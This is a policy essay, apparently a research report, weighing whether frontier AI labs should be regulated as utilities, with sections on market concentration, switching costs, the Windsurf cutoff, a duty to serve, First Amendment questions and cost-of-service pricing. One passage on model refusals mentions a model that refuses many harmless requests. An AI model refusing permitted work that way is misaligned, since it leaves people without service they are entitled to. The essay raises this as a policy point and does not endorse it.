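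Frontier labs sell an input to other businesses, which use the labs' models to write software, answer customers and run agents. But steelmakers and office-software companies also sell inputs, so this feature alone can't justify utility status.

Access through an API is also a service. Customers can't stockpile answers to future questions or buy access secondhand, so the lab controls each use. An open-weight model is closer to a good, since anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it and sell access to it.

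The limits on competition need more careful treatment, because Sitaraman counts any one of several as enough:

- **Natural monopoly or oligopoly:** one or a few firms can efficiently supply everyone. Monopoly looks unlikely for frontier models, but oligopoly is plausible.
- **Network effects:** the service becomes more valuable as more people use it. Labs may gain something from users' data, but far less than a social network gains from having everyone's friends on it.
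- **Functional monopoly:** a firm has an effective monopoly over some users, or at the point of sale, or because switching is expensive. This could describe a lab's relationship with customers who have built their products around its model.
- **Interconnection:** rival firms must connect to each other for the service to work, as postal services do across borders. Labs have no such need. Claude can answer a question without contacting ChatGPT.

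### How much competition there is in 2026

Goldstein and Salib count three companies at the frontier (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), or "maybe three and a half" with xAI. The market looks more or less concentrated depending on whether one counts money or usage.

The highest estimates of concentration are based on spending. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, published in November, puts businesses' annualized spending on deploying AI at $177 billion. According to a Chinese newspaper report on the study (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*), Anthropic received 55% of spending on model APIs (up from 40% a year earlier), OpenAI 31% (up from 27%) and Google 9% (down from 21%). Their combined share rose from 88% to 95%.

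Regulators often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results, up to a maximum of 10,000. Menlo's three shares alone produce a score of 4,067. That is far above the score of about 1,150 that the supply-chain paper on chokepoints gave for models by usage, which weakens the conclusion that models are much less concentrated than chips. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the score fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. It calls the latest figure "moderately concentrated", but under the 2023 federal merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800.

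Menlo's figures need some caution because the firm invests in Anthropic and drew on a survey of about 400 American business decision-makers. Other surveys give a different leader. In August 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) found that 33% of 162 businesses used OpenAI as their main platform for building agents, compared with 24% for Google and 11% for Anthropic. The same month, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported that corporate card and expense data showed OpenAI recovering against Anthropic.

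According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. A natural monopolist should not lose its market to a smaller rival in two years. But the lead can keep changing among three labs without a fourth entering the market, and the spending figures look more like that than like open competition.

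#### Prices

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 71% a year between early 2024 and October 2026. Almost all of the fall came from new models, as labs seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. The average price customers paid fell by only 17% a year, because many moved up to better models.

R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* describes American labs cutting prices to compete with each other while trying to keep cheap Chinese models from undercutting them. Prices still differ widely. In July 2026, according to Taboga, a million tokens of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, $30 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $6 from xAI's Grok 4.5. Running one standard set of tests cost about $5,630 with Fable 5 and $640 with Grok, a somewhat weaker model.

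Customers who pay nine times as much must think they are getting something for it. Anthropic also seems to have some power over terms. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic takes a hard line on discounts once customers have used up the tokens they bought, and that OpenAI has been more flexible in response. A monopolist could take the same hard line without worrying that a competitor would offer better terms.

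#### The lag of open-weight models

Goldstein and Salib estimate that open-weight models are about six months behind the frontier. The gap narrowed temporarily in July 2026, when the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Kimi K3 ranked third on a widely used index of model performance, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

A good open model limits what the leading labs can charge, because any company with enough chips can offer it. So far, open models have taken little of the labs' revenue. According to Menlo, they account for 19% of the tokens that American businesses use but only 4% of what businesses spend on them, partly because the average open-model token costs less than a fifth as much as a closed-model one.

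Published weights also don't fully replace a lab's service. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions when demand for Kimi K3 exceeded its computing capacity. Taboga adds that banks and hospitals want a supplier that will handle their data properly and accept liability if something goes wrong.

American labs' open-weight competitors are also overwhelmingly Chinese. Chinese developers receive 89% of what American businesses spend on open models, according to Menlo. If the federal government barred companies from using those models, the leading labs would face much less pressure on price. The gap could also widen if labs got better at preventing distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese developers of extracting about 16 million exchanges from Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot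 has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train Kimi K3.

#### Switching

Businesses rarely replace one lab with another. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that only 11% of business teams changed model provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. But businesses do add labs, and a company with accounts at three can send new work to whichever is best.

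Switching costs come mostly from what customers build around the model: instructions tuned to its behavior, connections to company databases, security permissions and tests. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that these costs can rise even as tokens get cheaper, particularly when a provider stores an agent's memory and the customer's data on its own systems.

The obstacles to switching can be overcome. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. On OpenRouter, where switching is easiest, Taboga calculates that closed models from the four leading American labs fell from 64% of tokens in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Their traffic still grew nearly fortyfold because the whole market grew even faster. These figures are consistent with a market in which labs must compete hard for new work but are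 less likely to lose work they already do.

#### A stricter test

McNish would regulate an asset as a natural monopoly only if it passed five tests. It must have economies of scale that never run out and products that differ little, and it must be clearly separable from the owner's competitive businesses. It must also have looked like a natural monopoly for long enough to be convincing, and regulating it must serve a compelling social purpose.

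Frontier models might meet the test for economies of scale, and supporters of regulation could argue that they meet the one for social purpose. They would fail the test for product differences, and they would fail the test for time because no lab has held an unchallenged lead for long. McNish's caution about time comes from the deregulation of the 1970s to 1990s, when reformers were right that airlines and trucking could be competitive but misjudged which parts of the telephone and electricity industries could be.

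### Are chips and clouds better candidates?

The concentration is clearest in hardware. Sitaraman and Narechania, in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, put Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics chips at 80% to 95%. That figure dates from 2023, and Google's own chips have since become more serious competition. A single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

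But chips fit the rest of Sitaraman's description badly. They are goods that a buyer can keep for years, rent out or resell. An American utility commission would also have trouble regulating the narrowest bottlenecks, because ASML and the chipmaker TSMC are foreign companies.

Cloud computing fits the utility model better than frontier AI labs do. Its capital costs are enormous, and one customer's rented server is much like another's. Ramzanali (2025), in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, argues that policymakers have neglected cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of the market. He compares these companies to the railroads that controlled 90% of the coal business around 1900 and could therefore favor their own coal over that of mines that relied on them for transport. States and then Congress responded with rules against discriminatory pricing.

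The cloud companies have a similar conflict of interest. All three own stakes in frontier labs, and Google also runs its own, so each could give a lab it has invested in priority access to scarce computers. Ramzanali says that cloud companies already favor firms they have invested in over other startups. Sitaraman and Narechania add that cloud companies make leaving expensive by charging customers to move data out and tying them to multiyear contracts.

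The case for regulating clouds rests more on these conflicts than on concentration, because the supply-chain paper gave cloud computing a concentration score of about 1,410, well below Menlo's score for models. The two scores come from different sources, though, and count different things. A legislature worried about favoritism would have good reason to start with clouds, but one worried mainly about how much businesses pay for AI could find nearly as much reason to look at models.

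### Can dependence be enough without monopoly?

Utility law has always applied to more than monopolies. McNish notes that the newer theory of utility law, which Sitaraman helped develop, treats natural monopoly as one of six alternative reasons to regulate. Innkeepers' old duty to accept travelers shows how another reason could apply, because even in a town with several inns, a traveler turned away late at night depended on whichever one was still open.

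A startup can be in a similar position after it has built a product on one lab's model. It could choose among labs at the beginning, but a year later, replacing the model might take months of testing and rewriting. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's neutrality proposal takes startups in this position as its starting point.

Being tied to one lab is riskier for a customer when the lab is also a competitor. Programming tools are the largest market for business AI applications, worth $34 billion a year by Menlo's estimate, and Anthropic and OpenAI both sell their own. A startup with a rival tool may therefore have to buy its most important input from a competitor.

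This kind of dependence is a reason for narrow rules, such as requiring notice before a cutoff or banning worse terms for competitors, but a poor reason to regulate every sale a lab makes. People depend on grocers too, and competition usually protects them well enough. Competition also protects a business that is still choosing a lab, because it can compare prices and walk away, but it does much less for one that has already committed, as the startup has.

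## What would a duty to serve all customers on equal terms require of an AI lab?

A lab with this duty would have to publish its prices and conditions, accept every customer who met them, and give similar customers the same models, speed and price. It could still charge large customers less and turn away dangerous ones, but only under written rules that it could defend to a regulator. The biggest changes would be in how labs treat competitors, whom they now exclude by contract, and how they choose who gets early access to models with dangerous capabilities.

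### Serving, equal treatment and published terms

The duty to serve limits a company's power to refuse customers but doesn't eliminate it. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a research group, explains that a railroad can adjust how it fills a request and need not commit unlimited resources to it, but can't flatly refuse without good cause. An electric company can disconnect a household that doesn't pay, though state rules usually require notice first.

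Nondiscrimination concerns how a company treats one customer compared with another. A lab that refused every coding startup would treat them equally but breach a duty to serve. If it accepted them all but answered one startup's requests more slowly, it would be discriminating without refusing anyone.

A legislature can impose a duty to serve or a nondiscrimination rule without the other, and the choice affects who benefits. Nondiscrimination mostly helps businesses, which can point to a competitor that got better terms. A person whose account a lab has closed may have no such comparison to make, so a duty to serve would help them more. Chen (2026), in *Access to Generative AI*, considers whether AI is following the path of older technologies, where access began as a privilege and became a right once people needed it to take part in society.

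A tariff makes both obligations easier to enforce, because the regulator can reject or investigate the prices a company files, and the company must then charge exactly those prices, even if it has privately agreed to different ones. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that a bankrupt trucking company could collect its filed rate, if that rate was reasonable, from a shipper that had negotiated a lower one.

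Tariffs would stop AI labs from giving secret discounts. A lab could still negotiate a package with a large bank, but it would have to publish the terms and offer them to any other customer that could meet them. The FCC let AT&T sell to large businesses on that basis in the early 1990s.

Requiring labs to publish their terms would have drawbacks. Labs release new models every few months and would have to file new terms each time. They could also see one another's prices and match them instead of undercutting them. Partly because of this risk, the FCC abolished tariffs (public filings of prices and terms) for most long-distance calls in the late 1990s. The risk would be serious in AI because three labs receive most of what businesses spend on model APIs.

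### Which differences are unjust?

The Communications Act of 1934 prohibits only "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination between customers of similar services, so some discrimination is lawful. Courts ask whether the services are alike, whether the company offered them on different terms, and whether it had a good reason.

Volume discounts can pass this test. In 1892 the Supreme Court let the Baltimore & Ohio Railroad sell cheaper tickets to groups of ten or more. But in the 1960s the FCC rejected two of AT&T's bulk discounts on leased lines because AT&T could not justify them by lower costs or by the competition it faced.

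Suppose a lab normally charges $10 per million tokens, and a customer that promises to send its work at night costs $2 less per million to serve. The lab could easily defend charging that customer $8 if it offered the same price to everyone who made the same promise, but it would have trouble defending a $5 price offered only to a startup it had invested in. Safety can justify different treatment too. A lab could ask for more proof of identity from a customer doing virus research than from one summarizing invoices, as long as it asked the same of every virus researcher.

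*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) adapts the 1934 wording to AI. Its sample bill covers prices, speed, usage limits, reliability and access to new model versions. Labs could sell faster service at a higher price, but could not charge customers for switching to another lab or use a customer's confidential business information to compete with that customer. They would have to post their prices, discounts and grounds for refusal on their websites. The bill is much lighter than full utility regulation because labs would not need a regulator to approve their prices and would have no separate duty to serve.

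### From the telegraph to Carterfone

Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, presented the idea to a Senate subcommittee on July 30, 2026. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026) traces it to Samuel Morse's telegraph company, the first in America. In 1846 the company adopted a bylaw that promised to send messages in the order they arrived, "without regard to sex, wealth, or station", except for government messages in emergencies. New York made the principle law in 1848, and in 1860 Congress made it a condition of the subsidy for a transcontinental line. Connecticut extended its telegraph rule to telephones in 1879 by adding the words "or telephone" to the statute.

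These rules protected people who sent messages, and the *Carterfone* decision of 1968 also protected companies that built products for the network. Thomas Carter sold a cradle that held a telephone handset against a two-way radio, so someone in an oil field could talk to someone on an ordinary phone. AT&T's tariff banned equipment that AT&T had not supplied. The FCC ruled that the ban was unreasonable and discriminatory because it covered harmless devices, though AT&T could still set technical standards to protect its network. Ramzanali credits the decision with making room for the answering machine, fax machine and modem.

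AT&T then required customers to rent a protective device from it before connecting other companies' equipment. The FCC ended that practice in the second half of the 1970s by writing its own technical standards and registering equipment that met them. Because AT&T had a financial reason to call its competitors' products dangerous, customers could not rely on equal access until the FCC wrote the standards.

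The closest thing in AI to Carter's cradle is a harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a January 2026 news report that Anthropic had cracked down on unauthorized use of Claude through other companies' harnesses. Under a *Carterfone* rule, Anthropic could ban a harness for overloading its systems or hiding who was using the model, but not merely for competing with Claude Code, its own coding tool.

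### The Windsurf case

Windsurf made a coding tool that ran on several labs' models, including Claude. By April 2025 its sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for $3 billion. The press reported a deal on May 5. Less than a month later, according to *AI Neutrality*, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose API access to Claude 3-series Sonnet models. Some frustrated users moved to competing tools.

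A spokesperson said Anthropic was prioritizing capacity for "sustainable partnerships". But Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the main reason for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude was its reported sale to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned a shortage of computing resources.

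OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf never closed. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, another coding company, bought the rest of the business. By November 2025, Windsurf was listing Anthropic's models again.

In his Senate testimony, Ramzanali used the case to argue that Congress should consider barring labs from unreasonably discriminating among similarly situated customers in price, speed or quality. He wanted the rule to cover every company that supplies startups while competing with them, and to apply only to future conduct. *AI Neutrality* concludes that such a rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting Windsurf off, charging it more or limiting its requests.

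That conclusion is probably right, but it depends on which customers were comparable to Windsurf. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it gave Windsurf no direct access, although Windsurf's users could still use the model through their own Anthropic accounts. The American Bazaar reported that three competing tools, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, seemed to have direct access. Copilot belongs to Microsoft, then a major investor in OpenAI. Anthropic was therefore willing to supply a company with close ties to its main competitor, which makes its treatment of Windsurf look harder to justify.

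Anthropic could reply that owning a company is different from investing in one. If OpenAI owned Windsurf, it could see Claude's answers to Windsurf's users and study them or train on them. But no sale had closed, and a contract term forbidding that use would have been a milder precaution than cutting Windsurf off.

The capacity argument is weaker still, even though the shortage may well have been real. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes a later period in which Anthropic struggled for months to meet demand and lowered some customers' limits at peak hours. But under utility law, a shortage justifies rationing customers by a common rule, not dropping the one that a competitor wants to buy. In 1910 the Supreme Court upheld a federal order that required a railroad to count the cars carrying its own fuel when it divided scarce coal cars among mines. By the same logic, Anthropic would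 have to count Claude Code's use of its computers when it rationed everyone else's.

Ramzanali and Rajan want labs to treat outside startups as well as they treat their own applications, but their sample bill protects "customers", including customers that the lab owns. Anthropic could argue that Claude Code isn't a customer because it is a product. A finished statute would need to explicitly cover a lab's own use of its models.

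Existing antitrust law would have done little to help Windsurf. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) notes that even a monopolist can often lawfully refuse to deal with a competitor. It also makes the best case against worrying much about cutoffs, which is that a coding startup can move to OpenAI, Google or a cheap Chinese model. Windsurf had other models to offer, and it survived. But a startup that moves to another leading lab will again be buying from a competitor.

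### How current practices would fare

Labs could keep most of their ordinary usage policies under such a duty. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) found 127 distinct restrictions in the policies of 30 developers, from spam and harassment to political content and medical advice. Anthropic had 69 of them. Klyman also found that developers alone decide what is acceptable and rarely explain how they enforce their rules. A utility-style law would require a lab to publish its restrictions, apply them evenly, and give a customer who lost an account a reason and a way to appeal.

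Bans on competitors would be much harder to justify under a duty to serve all customers on equal terms. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to build "a competing product or service", to train competing models, or to resell access without approval. Brookings points out that this wording could cover a legal or financial application as soon as Anthropic sells one of its own. Google and OpenAI have narrower terms, which focus on customers who develop competing models. Anthropic has enforced its ban against other labs. It cut off OpenAI in August 2025 for using Claude to test GPT-5 before the model's release, and in January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor.

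A ban on competing applications would almost certainly be unjust discrimination, since its purpose is to protect the lab's other business. The ban on resale would also be vulnerable, because the FCC struck down similar limits on reselling leased telephone lines in 1976. A ban on training competing models is easier to defend, because it applies to every customer and stops them from copying an expensive product by collecting its answers. But it would not justify refusing to let OpenAI use Claude for ordinary office work.

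Regional limits raise fewer problems, because an American utility owes its duty only to customers in its service area, which a statute could define as the United States. Limits based on ownership are harder to reconcile with the duty. In September 2025 Anthropic said it would refuse to serve companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operated. The sample bill would let a lab refuse companies that a foreign adversary controls and anyone on a federal sanctions list. Any government limits on who may use a model would also override the duty.

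A lab with a duty to serve everyone could still check customers' identities. OpenAI has required some API customers to verify their identity with a government ID before they can use its advanced models, and electric companies also ask new customers who they are. A check would become discriminatory if the lab waived it for partners or made it so strict that only large companies could pass.

A lab that first gives a model with dangerous capabilities to organizations it has picked may be acting out of caution, but it also gives those organizations a head start. Under an equal-terms rule, a lab could still release a model in stages if it published the criteria for each stage. If it began with companies that defend hospitals or power grids, for example, any company that did such work and met the security conditions could join.

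Refusals of single requests are different because they come from the model, not from a decision about the customer. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent treats customers equally if it declines for all of them. A regulator could test this by sending the same requests from different accounts, repeating each one many times because models don't always give the same answer. The rule would not limit how much a model refuses, so a lab could comply while selling everyone, on the same terms, a model that refuses many harmless requests.

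### Railroads and poisonous cargo

Railroads are the best test of whether a company can have a duty to serve and still be safe. Early in 2009 Union Pacific was resisting a request to carry chlorine, which is poisonous to inhale, to four distant destinations. The railroad said that all four had ample supplies of chlorine within 300 miles and that the shipments would pass through cities the government considered likely targets, Progressive Railroading reported. In June the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads' commercial terms, ruled that Union Pacific had to quote a price and carry the chlorine, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2009).

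Union Pacific had a sensible safety argument, but the decision wasn't the railroad's to make. Agencies in the Department of Transportation set the rules for packaging hazardous cargo and running the trains that carry it, and the Transportation Security Administration adds rules to protect against attacks. Shippers must use approved tank cars, label them, describe the contents accurately and have a security plan. According to the Association of American Railroads, once a shipper has done this, the railroad has to move the cargo unless an inspection suggests a problem.

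A federal appeals court said in *Riffin v. Surface Transportation Board* that this duty requires railroads to carry hazardous materials where the responsible agencies have issued comprehensive safety rules, according to a National Academies digest of railroad cases.

In *Why Do Freight Railroads Transport Hazmat?*, the railroads' association complains that regulation underprices the risk they have to take in carrying hazardous materials. Chemical Facility Security News (2013) reported that the board refused to let Union Pacific make shippers of poisonous chemicals cover any accident that was not the railroad's fault. The American Chemistry Council (2023), which represents the shippers, objected that another railroad was demanding similar protection and at least $100 million of insurance. A law that made labs serve risky customers would start the same argument about who pays when something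 goes wrong.

An AI equivalent would need a safety agency separate from the body that enforced equal treatment. The agency would decide which capabilities were hazardous and what customers had to do to use them. For a model that is very good at breaking into computers, the agency might require customers to prove their identity, list the systems they have permission to test, and keep records. The lab would then have to serve everyone who met those conditions, including companies it would prefer to refuse.

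American safety oversight fell far short of this when Ramzanali testified. He described a system in which labs test their own models and report incidents voluntarily. He asked Congress to require government testing before release, and fixes for any serious risks of cyberattack or of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Testing would help an agency classify a model, but it would not determine which customers could have it. If lawmakers followed the condition in *Riffin*, they would let labs keep refusing customers on safety grounds until an agency had written comprehensive rules.

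The sample bill doesn't clearly let a lab refuse a suspicious customer either. One of its exceptions is evidently meant to let labs protect themselves against malicious, fraudulent or illegal activity, but as drafted it provides only that nothing in the bill *requires* a lab to do so. A court might read the exception broadly, or might find the refusal reasonable under the general rule, but a lab's ability to refuse customers for safety reasons should not depend on either ruling.

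Even a well-drafted rule would be harder to apply to AI than to chlorine. Chlorine is labeled and is dangerous whoever ships it, and the main worry is an accident, while with AI the main worry is often the customer's purpose. A hospital's security team and an extortionist may send identical requests to find flaws in the hospital's software. Labs would therefore need to be able to suspend a customer within minutes, with the regulator reviewing the decision afterward. That review would have to be quick and thorough, because a lab has the same incentive AT&T had to declare its competitors dangerous.

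### Would the duty violate the First Amendment?

Labs could argue that requiring them to serve a customer amounts to compelling them to speak. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, offers two grounds for treating AI outputs as protected speech: people's right to receive information, and labs' right to editorial control when they choose training data, set objectives and build guardrails. He bases the second on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media platforms could remove or rank posts.

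The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority also said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards, and that a state may not interfere just to get a better balance of views. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wondered whether the same would be true if a company let an AI tool decide what to remove.

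A lab would keep its free speech rights if it became a utility. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), California's regulator had ordered a power company to include a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes four times a year. The Supreme Court struck down the order 5–3 because it forced the company to help spread views it opposed. Nobody in the case suggested that the company had a constitutional right to choose which customers it supplied.

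The distinction between regulating conduct and regulating speech is the best reply to the labs. In 2006 the Supreme Court upheld a law that penalized universities if their law schools gave military recruiters less help than they gave other employers, reasoning that the law regulated what the schools did, not what they said. If Congress made Anthropic sell to Windsurf on the terms it gave Cursor, Claude's answers would stay the same and one more company would receive them.

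Labs have a stronger free-speech argument than phone companies, though, because their models write the text. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected a free-speech challenge to net neutrality partly because internet providers presented themselves as neutral carriers of other people's content. Labs, by contrast, advertise the care they take over how their models behave. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites whose message she rejected. But she was willing to work for gay customers on other projects, so while a lab could use the case to defend a model's refusal to write certain things, the case would give much less support to refusing to serve a startup because OpenAI wants to buy it.

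No court has yet settled whether the output of a language model is protected speech. A federal court in Florida was the first to face the question, in a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI's chatbots. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech but declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The case later settled (Lyons 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*). Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts the ruling with one from a Georgia state court, which suggested that such output could be expressive.

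More rulings are likely, because AI developers face nearly 100 liability suits, according to a count cited in the Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI*. In October 2026, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported that the parties in a federal case over a mass shooting at Florida State University were disputing whether free speech protections shield OpenAI.

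FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed in the Character.AI case, warns that if the labs lost, the government would have almost limitless power over what AI systems may tell people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation adds that output can reflect the choices of both developers and users. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects people who use a model to create something, but not the model itself as a speaker. If the rights belong largely to users, a duty to serve looks less threatening because it gives more people access. But that wouldn't entitle users to service, since their right to receive information restrains the government, not private companies.

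Even if output is speech, courts would have to decide how strictly to review an equal-access law. The Supreme Court made a similar choice in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), which concerned a law that made cable companies carry local television stations. It accepted that cable companies were speakers but applied a moderate test because the law did not depend on what the stations said, and three years later it upheld the law 5–4. A rule that labs must treat similar customers alike would have a good chance under that test, but a rule that a model must answer every lawful question would probably fail because it would dictate what the lab's own product writes.

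## How would a regulator set an AI lab's prices and profits?

U.S. regulators usually add up a company's reasonable costs, add a fair profit on the money invested in it, and set prices that bring in the total. Using Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026, a regulator could justify raising the company's prices by about 6% or cutting them by about 12%, depending on which costs it accepted. Other accounting choices would matter just as much, because Anthropic rents most of its equipment and spends far more on computing for other purposes, mainly research, than on answering customers' requests.

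### The formula

Cost-of-service regulation rests on one equation:

Required revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × rate base)

Operating costs include wages, fuel and rent. Depreciation spreads the price of a long-lived asset over the years the company uses it. The rate base is the capital invested in the business, less the depreciation that customers have already paid.

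Customers repay operating costs dollar for dollar, and all of the company's profit comes from the last term. The allowed rate of return is an average of what lenders and shareholders require. If a company raises half its money by borrowing at 5% and half from shareholders who require 11%, its allowed rate of return is 8%.

### A rate case, step by step

A state commission usually applies the formula in a proceeding called a rate case:

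1. The company files new prices, with evidence of its costs and sales over a "test year". This is usually a recent 12-month period or a forecast of the next one.
2. The commission suspends the new prices, often for most of a year, while its staff, a consumer advocate and large customers examine the company's books and question its witnesses.
3. The commission decides which operating costs customers should pay. Many commissions make shareholders pay for charitable gifts and for advertising that only polishes the company's image.
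4. It decides which investments belong in the rate base.
5. It sets the rate of return, after hearing experts disagree about what investors require.
6. It divides the required revenue among classes of customers, such as households and factories, and converts each share into prices.

The new prices normally last until the next case. Until then, the company keeps the savings if it cuts its costs and bears the loss if they rise.

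Commissions use two tests to keep bad spending out of prices. One is the prudence test, under which customers pay only for decisions that a reasonable manager could have made with the information available at the time. In 1985 New York's commission refused to let a Long Island power company charge customers for about $1.4 billion of the cost of its Shoreham nuclear plant, because the company had mismanaged construction. The economists Thomas Lyon and John Mayo later found that state commissions had refused about $19 billion of such costs between 1981 and 1991.

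An asset passes the "used and useful" test if it serves customers. A half-built power plant that the company sensibly abandoned would pass the prudence test but fail this one. States differ in how strictly they apply it, and some let a company recover the cost of an abandoned plant without earning a return on it.

### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic added its third-quarter results to its registration statement on November 2, 2026. In the three months to September 30, it had revenue of $16.956 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*) and an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its operating costs, including depreciation, were therefore $17.523 billion. These figures are unaudited.

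Suppose that Anthropic had a rate base of $20 billion and that the regulator allowed a return of 2.5% a quarter, or roughly 10% a year. The required revenue would be

$17.52 billion + (2.5% × $20 billion) = $18.02 billion

That is $1.07 billion more than Anthropic took in, so prices would have to rise by about 6% if customers bought the same amount. The calculation leaves out income tax. If the whole $500 million return were taxable at the federal rate of 21%, Anthropic would need about $133 million more, although tax losses from earlier years might cover it.

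Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it came from an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. A regulator would leave that charge out, because the rate of return already covers the cost of raising money.

A regulator would also question some of the operating costs. According to Nolan, they included $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity. If the regulator excluded these charges like other charitable gifts, the 6% increase would become a cut of more than 5%. Nolan also reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15%, excluding the donation charges and the shares it gives employees as pay. Commissions often object to pay that depends on the share price, so a strict one might exclude the shares too.

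| Costs the regulator accepts | Costs | Return | Required revenue | Change in prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reported operating costs | $17.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $18.0 billion | Up 6% |
| All except donation matching | $15.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $16.0 billion | Down 6% |
| All except donation matching and pay in shares | $14.4 billion | $0.5 billion | $14.9 billion | Down 12% |

Excluding the shares entirely would be harsh, since Anthropic would probably have to pay its engineers more cash to replace them.

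The largest prudence dispute would be about computing. Anthropic blamed its loss partly on $5 billion of computing bought under short-term contracts, at prices well above those in its multiyear deals. If long-term contracts would have been 30% cheaper, the company paid an extra $1.5 billion, or about 9% of its revenue, because it hadn't reserved enough capacity in advance. It has admitted to underestimating its needs in the past, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

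But Anthropic's revenue was only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Reserving enough computers then for a business twelve times as large would have looked reckless. Since the test excludes hindsight, Anthropic would probably win this argument.

It has since reversed course. By November it had committed to spending $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If demand fell short, a commission would have to decide whether those contracts had been prudent, with far more money at stake than at Shoreham.

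#### Checking the costs

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to Anthropic, own stakes in it, resell its models and compete with it. Utility regulators look closely at purchases from related companies, because a utility can overpay a related company and recover the money from customers. In 1930 the Supreme Court told a lower court to examine what Illinois Bell paid for equipment from Western Electric, because AT&T controlled both companies. Anthropic's cloud suppliers don't have that kind of control over it, so it has less reason to overpay them, but a regulator would still want to see the prices.

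Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complain that Anthropic gets more than 40% of its revenue through three companies' cloud marketplaces but does not disclose how much it pays each company or how much it earns through each. They want securities regulators to demand these figures for investors' sake. A utility commission could routinely require them and make every lab keep its accounts in the same format.

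#### Prices that are out of date on arrival

A rate case assumes that the test year resembles the period when the new prices will apply. Anthropic's finances change too fast for that assumption to hold. Global Data Center Hub reports that the company's computing and infrastructure expense was 160% of revenue in 2025 and 55% in the first half of 2026. A commission that used 2025 as its test year would have had to raise prices by at least 60% just to cover that expense, and the increase would have taken effect after the expense had fallen well below revenue. Using a forecast test year would help only if the forecast were accurate.

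The 6% increase also assumes that customers would accept it. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, as Herrera and Kahn report in *Anthropic’s S-1 makes clear it’s on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). At the end of June, Anthropic's customers had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

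An electric company can usually collect its required revenue because its customers can't switch to another supplier. If a 6% price increase led Anthropic's customers to buy 6% less, its revenue would hardly change, and it would still owe most of the rent on its computers. It could ask the commission for another increase, but that would drive away more customers.

### What counts as capital?

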